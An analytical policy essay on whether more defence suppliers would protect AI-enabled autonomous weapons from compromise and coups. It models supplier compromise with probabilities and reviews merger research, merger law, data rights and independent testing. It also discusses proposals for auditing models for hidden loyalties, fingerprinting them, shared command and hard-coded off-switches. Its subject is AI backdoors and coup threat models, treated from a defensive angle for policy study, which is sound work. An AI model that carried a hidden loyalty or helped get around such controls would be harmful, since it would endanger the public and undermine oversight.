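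## Whether more suppliers would be safer

Buying weapons from more companies would make it much harder for anyone to disable or capture most of the American arsenal through its suppliers. It would help much less against someone who needs only a small part of the arsenal, and could give that person more chances to succeed.

### One supplier, five or fifty

Suppose several companies of equal size make the same kind of drone. An attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising each company, which here means gaining enough hidden control to make its drones fail or obey someone else. Success at one company does not change the chance of success at the others.

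On average the attacker gets 5 percent of production, however many companies there are. With one company, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting everything, while with fifty, the attacker usually gets a few companies that each make 2 percent of the drones.

The chance of compromising at least one of *n* companies is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 23 percent for five companies and 92 percent for fifty. To control more than half of the drones made by five companies, the attacker has to compromise at least three. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so the chance is

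(10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²) + (5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%

| Equal suppliers | Average share compromised | Chance of at least one supplier | Chance of at least a tenth of production | Chance of over half of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 10% | practically zero |

The chance of getting a tenth of production matters because Davidson thinks 10 percent of a fully automated military might be enough for a coup, if the rest did nothing. By that standard, going from one supplier to ten raises the attacker's chance from 5 to 40 percent, since any one of the ten would be enough. With fifty suppliers, the attacker needs five of them and the chance falls to 10 percent, still twice the chance with one supplier. A spy who only wants to copy the drone's software needs just one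 careless company, so the spy's chance is best with fifty suppliers.

The 5 percent is invented, because nobody knows how often an attack on a real contractor would succeed. The comparison also depends on the companies being independent. If all fifty use the same AI model and the attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising it, the chance of losing the whole force is again at least 5 percent.

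Unequal sizes can also cancel the benefit of having more suppliers. If one of five companies makes 60 percent of the drones and the others make 10 percent each, the chance of losing over half of production is 5 percent, the same as with a single supplier. The HHI would be 4,000, compared with 2,000 for five equal companies, but a count of companies would be the same in both cases.

Some companies may also be easier to compromise than others. If small companies had weaker security and each of the fifty had a 10 percent risk, the average share compromised would double. A sole supplier might be better protected, but it would have to cut its risk from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent to match five ordinary companies on the chance of losing over half.

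Finally, the suppliers have to be able to replace one another. If fifty companies each make a different essential part of one missile, losing any one of them can stop production, so having fifty suppliers is a weakness.

### Why fewer might be safer

The Pentagon could inspect five companies more closely than fifty. If it had 100 software inspectors, it could send 20 to each of five companies but only two to each of fifty, so the risk at each company would probably rise. Drone factories would add to the work. Forethought wants close oversight of any automated factory that someone could quickly and discreetly convert to making autonomous weapons, even if its owner built it for something else.

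A large organisation can also spend more on security. Forethought opposes merging American AI development into a single project, but concedes that such a project could invest more in safety and make it harder for foreign governments to steal its models. A large weapons maker probably has the same advantages over a start-up, to a lesser degree. But it would also be a more attractive target, because one break-in would affect more weapons.

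Defenders of big contractors usually talk about scale rather than sabotage. In *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Clark (2022) argues that competition is worth having only if it makes weapons better, cheaper or more reliably available. She grants that it often does. When the Army reopened bidding for a family of trucks in 2009, Oshkosh won with a bid reportedly 33 percent below the previous price.

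But a new shipyard costs billions of dollars, and newcomers have to learn complicated contracting rules. Large companies with many products can also better survive sudden changes in funding from Congress, so Clark thinks letting them merge may keep them in business. She counts fifteen major prime contractors before the post-Cold War mergers, far fewer than the popular figure of 51, and doubts the country will return even to fifteen.

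Clark's examples of forced competition are mostly about delays. When only one company met an October 2019 deadline to compete for a new Army fighting vehicle, the Army cancelled the contest to attract more bidders, which set the programme back at least two to three years. For another armoured vehicle, the Army held an open contest that probably took an extra year or two, then chose BAE, which made the vehicle that the new one was based on. Clark does not estimate what the Army gained from having a choice, so the examples don't show that the delays outweighed the benefits of competition.

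### Why more might be safer

Pentagon officials have mainly worried about production. In January 2023, when the United States was trying to replace weapons it had sent to Ukraine, Halimah Najieb-Locke, the Pentagon official responsible for the defence industry's resilience, said that relying on fewer contractors limited everyone's ability to increase output (Thropp 2023). Small orders can limit production just as much, as they did with Tomahawk. Even so, a second plant gives the Pentagon a backup and another place to expand production.

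More suppliers also give the Pentagon more bargaining power. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a prime contractor that runs a whole programme without competitors can dictate costs and schedules because the government cannot replace it. Clark gives the example of TransDigm, which charged many times the cost of the materials for some aircraft parts. A congressional committee questioned TransDigm, but the company had broken no law, and the government could not force it to return the money. The Pentagon had made matters worse by ordering only a few parts at a time.

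The argument most relevant to coups is that with more companies, more people can refuse to help carry one out. Forethought points out that several AI developers of similar ability could use their systems to monitor one another's, which would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in any one system.

More suppliers would therefore make it harder to secretly corrupt the whole force, but a president could also more easily find one company willing to openly leave out legal safeguards.

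### What the 1990s mergers did to prices

*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) tests whether concentration weakens the Pentagon as a buyer, using records of 4.3 million contract awards and modifications from fiscal 1985 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000 the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract money rose from 21.7 to 31.3 percent.

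Comparing concentrated markets with other markets could mislead, because a company with a much better product may gain market share and also receive contracts without competition. Carril and Duggan avoided this problem by using the fact that one merger affects different markets differently. They divided the Pentagon's purchases into 97 product markets and calculated how much each of four large mergers would raise the HHI in each market if nothing else changed. For two companies with market shares *a* and *b*, the increase is

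(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Lockheed and Martin Marietta had 21.6 and 4.9 percent of the guided missile market before they merged, so the expected increase in concentration was about 210 points. In the Pentagon's "weapons" category, Martin Marietta had 20.7 percent and Lockheed only 0.02 percent, so the expected increase was less than one point. If concentration reduces competition, the merger should have had a much larger effect on missile contracts than on contracts in the "weapons" category.

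As a check, Carril and Duggan looked at the Lockheed Martin–Northrop Grumman merger that the government blocked in 1998. The markets it would have affected did not become less competitive, though they should have if companies simply planned mergers where competition was already fading.

The completed mergers did reduce competition. Carril and Duggan estimate that a merger of two companies with 10 percent of a market each, which adds 200 points to the HHI, increases the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. Such a merger also increases the share of money in cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15 percent. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the company's costs plus a fee, so it bears the risk of overruns. The cost-plus result is less certain because it weakened when Carril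 and Duggan allowed goods, services and research to follow separate trends.

Yet they found no sign that the Pentagon paid more. Spending fell in the markets most affected by the mergers relative to other markets, and changes to contracts after signing became less common. They also compared 118 major weapons programmes run by merging companies with 76 run by other companies. The estimated effect of the mergers was a 1 to 2 percent increase in a programme's total cost, too small to distinguish from chance.

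Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is the Pentagon's power as a buyer. A company that overcharges on one contract risks losing the next, and it may have no other customer for its weapons.

The study is good evidence against the claim that the mergers made weapons much more expensive. However, the contract records do not show how many items the Pentagon bought, so Carril and Duggan could not calculate the price per item. They also could not measure quality. They suggest that a company with fewer rivals might keep its price steady but do less field testing, or that the largest firms might gain too much influence over the officials who buy from them. Both possibilities matter more for the safety of AI-enabled weapons than a moderate price rise would, and the study cannot rule them out.

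### Stopping mergers

In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger control with the Justice Department, sued to block Lockheed Martin's $4.4 billion purchase of the rocket motor maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. The commissioners voted four to none to sue, and the case was the agency's first court challenge to a defence merger in decades.

Aerojet sold motors to Lockheed Martin and to Lockheed's rivals. Its only competitor was Northrop Grumman, which also makes missiles. If Lockheed had bought Aerojet, Raytheon and Boeing would have had to buy these motors from a competitor. The FTC (2022) argued that Lockheed could then refuse to supply its rivals, charge them more or give them worse engineering support. It also argued that Lockheed could use what Aerojet knew about its rivals' technology, costs and schedules, and direct Aerojet's research towards Lockheed's own missiles.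 Aerojet was the only proven American supplier of the thrusters that steer a missile-defence interceptor in its final approach.

Lockheed Martin (2022) said the purchase would have made the industry faster and more efficient and saved the government a lot of money. It dropped the deal on February 13, less than three weeks after the lawsuit, so no court decided which side was right.

An earlier deal offers some evidence for the FTC's fears. In 2018 the government allowed Northrop Grumman to buy Orbital ATK, the other large motor maker. Boeing later withdrew from the competition to build the Sentinel nuclear missile, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. Clark notes that one reported reason for the withdrawal was Boeing's dependence on Orbital ATK for the motor.

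Clark estimated in 2022 that the Air Force had probably saved at least a year and hundreds of millions of dollars by having only one bidder, though she left open whether this would raise costs later. Sentinel's estimated cost has since risen by $63 billion. A second bidder might not have prevented the increase, but it would have given the Pentagon another missile to consider.

Merger control preserves independent suppliers and the Pentagon's bargaining power. However, blocking a merger gives up any savings it would have produced, and a company may fail because it could not find a buyer. Merger control also cannot create a new supplier, and it offers little protection against a hidden loyalty in software.

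The FTC and the Justice Department can still challenge defence mergers, with advice from the Pentagon. The Pentagon's February 2022 report on competition recommended stricter oversight, as the FTC noted when Lockheed Martin abandoned its planned purchase of Aerojet. L3Harris bought Aerojet the next year. It was not among the missile makers the FTC had named as Lockheed Martin's competitors, so it had less reason to withhold motors from them. But the Pentagon is now an investor in that motor business as well as an adviser on mergers.

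Mullins warns that blaming the industry's problems on the Pentagon's 1993 merger policy leads to remedies that further weaken the government. Her point applies to merger control too, because blocking a merger keeps a company independent but doesn't give the Pentagon the engineers it needs to judge that company's work.

### Paying for second sources

A second source can remove a single point of failure without adding a prime contractor. Suppose a missile has fifty essential parts, each from a different company, and each company has an independent 5 percent chance of stopping production in a given year. The chance that the missile will lack at least one part is 92 percent. If each part has a second, equally reliable supplier that could meet all the demand, the chance of losing both suppliers of any one part is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The chance of this happening to at least one of the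 fifty parts is

1 − 0.9975⁵⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Adding suppliers also gives an attacker more chances to tamper with the missile. The missile now has a hundred suppliers, and if an attacker had a 5 percent chance of compromising each, the chance of compromising at least one would be over 99 percent. A fault in one supplier's part would affect only some of the missiles, but the Army would have to find out which ones. Second sources therefore make the most sense for parts that inspectors can test thoroughly, such as casings and motors, and less sense for complicated software.

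The Pentagon would have to pay for extra tools, for qualifying the second supplier's product and for enough orders to keep both companies in business. It could limit the expense by adding second suppliers only for the parts that would take longest to replace.

US law favours competition but does not guarantee a second source. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires open bidding for most purchases, with exceptions for emergencies and when only one responsible supplier exists. Officials can therefore keep buying from a sole supplier if they justify it in writing.

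Proposals for fiscal 2027 go somewhat further. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon find ways to qualify new American-made explosives and propellants faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to buy more low-cost munitions and run a trial of cheaper air-defence interceptors. The Senate committee would also require contractors to submit plans for investing in production, or face limits on what they pay their shareholders. This requirement could lead to larger factories without adding any suppliers.

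### Open interfaces and rights to software

Changing software suppliers requires an interface that other companies can use, and often technical data on how the weapon works. The Air Force has such an interface for its drone wingmen, but it would still need a competitor with software ready to install.

Open interfaces and data rights reduce vendor lock-in, and access to the code would let outside engineers look for hidden faults. But companies that have to share their work may charge more or keep their best technology out of military products. Wider access to the code also gives spies more places to steal it from.

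Congress has debated this mostly as a "right to repair", which would let the armed forces fix equipment without depending on its maker. It removed most of the proposed reforms from the defence policy law for fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that, as a compromise, the law requires the Pentagon to build a digital inventory of technical data for its weapons. Officials can use an inventory to see what data they lack, but it does not make contractors provide that data.

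Both chambers tried again in 2026. The House committee's bill, which passed on June 4, includes an amendment to give the Pentagon the data it needs for maintenance and repair, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

The Senate committee's more ambitious bill would by default give the government "government-purpose rights" to technical data and software delivered under a contract for noncommercial products, Defense Daily reports. Such rights normally let the government share the material with another contractor for government work, but not for ordinary commercial sales. A company would have to justify any exemption. The default might not apply to a company that sold its autonomy software as a commercial product.

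Neither proposal was certain to become law. While negotiators were still working on the final bill, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House committee, doubted that major right-to-repair reforms would survive, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

The May draft from the House Armed Services Committee would also give the Pentagon 180 days to set standards for a common operating system for small drones. The system would have to run on hardware from different makers and accept applications from several companies, explicitly to avoid vendor lock-in. A separate section would require a plan for obtaining the F-35 data that the Pentagon still lacks.

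A common operating system would let the Pentagon switch between versions if several companies wrote their own to a shared standard, but if every drone ran the same version, one bad update could disable them all. The draft directs the Pentagon to use commercially available products as far as practicable, which could easily favour the product that is furthest along. To get the benefit of open interfaces, the Pentagon would have to keep at least two independent versions in use and pay for both.

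### Independent testing

Unlike adding suppliers, testing can reduce the average damage. If testers caught half of all compromised suppliers before delivery, the average share of compromised drones would fall from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, whether there was one supplier or fifty. This depends on the testers not making the same mistakes as the suppliers.

Forethought recommends that independent groups try to make advanced AI models break their rules in a wide range of situations. It also recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties, with access to each model's training data and, ideally, its training code. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several safe places. If someone later altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match. Fingerprinting cannot replace the audit, because it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had put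 in during training.

These checks take time and skilled people, and companies will be reluctant to show outsiders their most valuable code. The checks also increase the number of people who could leak it. Forethought suggests that if a company refuses to give outside auditors full access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one. That would be better than nothing, but the company under suspicion would then be doing the most important check itself.

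US policy has mostly moved away from independent testing since the Pentagon cut its operational testing office in 2025. The House committee's May draft would require at least one test corridor for small drones and their autonomy software, where the military could test them against jamming. More test sites would be useful, but they would not make the testers more independent of the manufacturers.

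### Rules for military AI

Forethought's proposals for military AI are meant to prevent coups rather than production failures, and some would help even if one company made all the weapons. The most basic proposal is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. They should also refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a developer's security, since these acts may not always be illegal.

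The difficulty is deciding what the law requires in an unclear case. An AI could follow the intentions of the people who wrote the law, but they could have intentions that nobody else knows about. If it obeyed a committee's interpretation, the committee could use the AI to seize power. If it relied on its own reading, someone might find a loophole. Forethought has no complete answer. It recommends testing the rules against a very large number of unusual cases before deployment, and admits that overly cautious rules would make the systems less useful and so easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

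The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but it was not designed to prevent coups. Forethought also hoped that AI companies could set limits in their contracts with governments, and thought this would be relatively easy to arrange. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic suggests it is harder than that, though contracts may still help when the government accepts the terms, as OpenAI says the Pentagon did.

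A more speculative rule would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving any human uprising to human soldiers. US law already restricts the use of federal troops at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use them in some circumstances.

Forethought also wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, as they now command small groups of soldiers. Alternatively, orders to a large group could require approval from several senior people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

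If an order needed approval from three of five officials, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of supporting a coup, the chance of a coup order being approved would be about 0.1 percent, the same as for compromising three of five suppliers. But a president who could dismiss the officials could replace any who refused, so they would need protection from dismissal. Requiring all five to agree would be stricter, but any one of them could then block a lawful order in an emergency. Shared control is still only a proposal, and it conflicts with the American tradition of a single commander-in-chief.

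The same is true of a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, which Forethought wants engineers to hard-code so that it does not depend on the AI behaving as intended. A switch could stop a coup even if every audit had missed a secret loyalty. But if one switch worked on the whole fleet, an enemy who gained control of it could disable the fleet at the start of a war, and coup plotters could do the same if the fleet was defending the government. Separate switches for different groups of weapons would reduce that danger but make shutdown slower.

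The Forethought proposal most relevant to the number of suppliers is "balance of production". Several companies would make autonomous weapons, so that no single company could supply enough disloyal machines for a coup. AI from several independent developers would also have to design and control the weapons. If one developer's model is clearly the best, this second condition is harder to meet than the first, because some contractors would have to use a weaker model, which might make their weapons worse. The Pentagon already buys from more than one AI developer, but no public rule appears to prevent all of its drone makers from designing their products with the same model.
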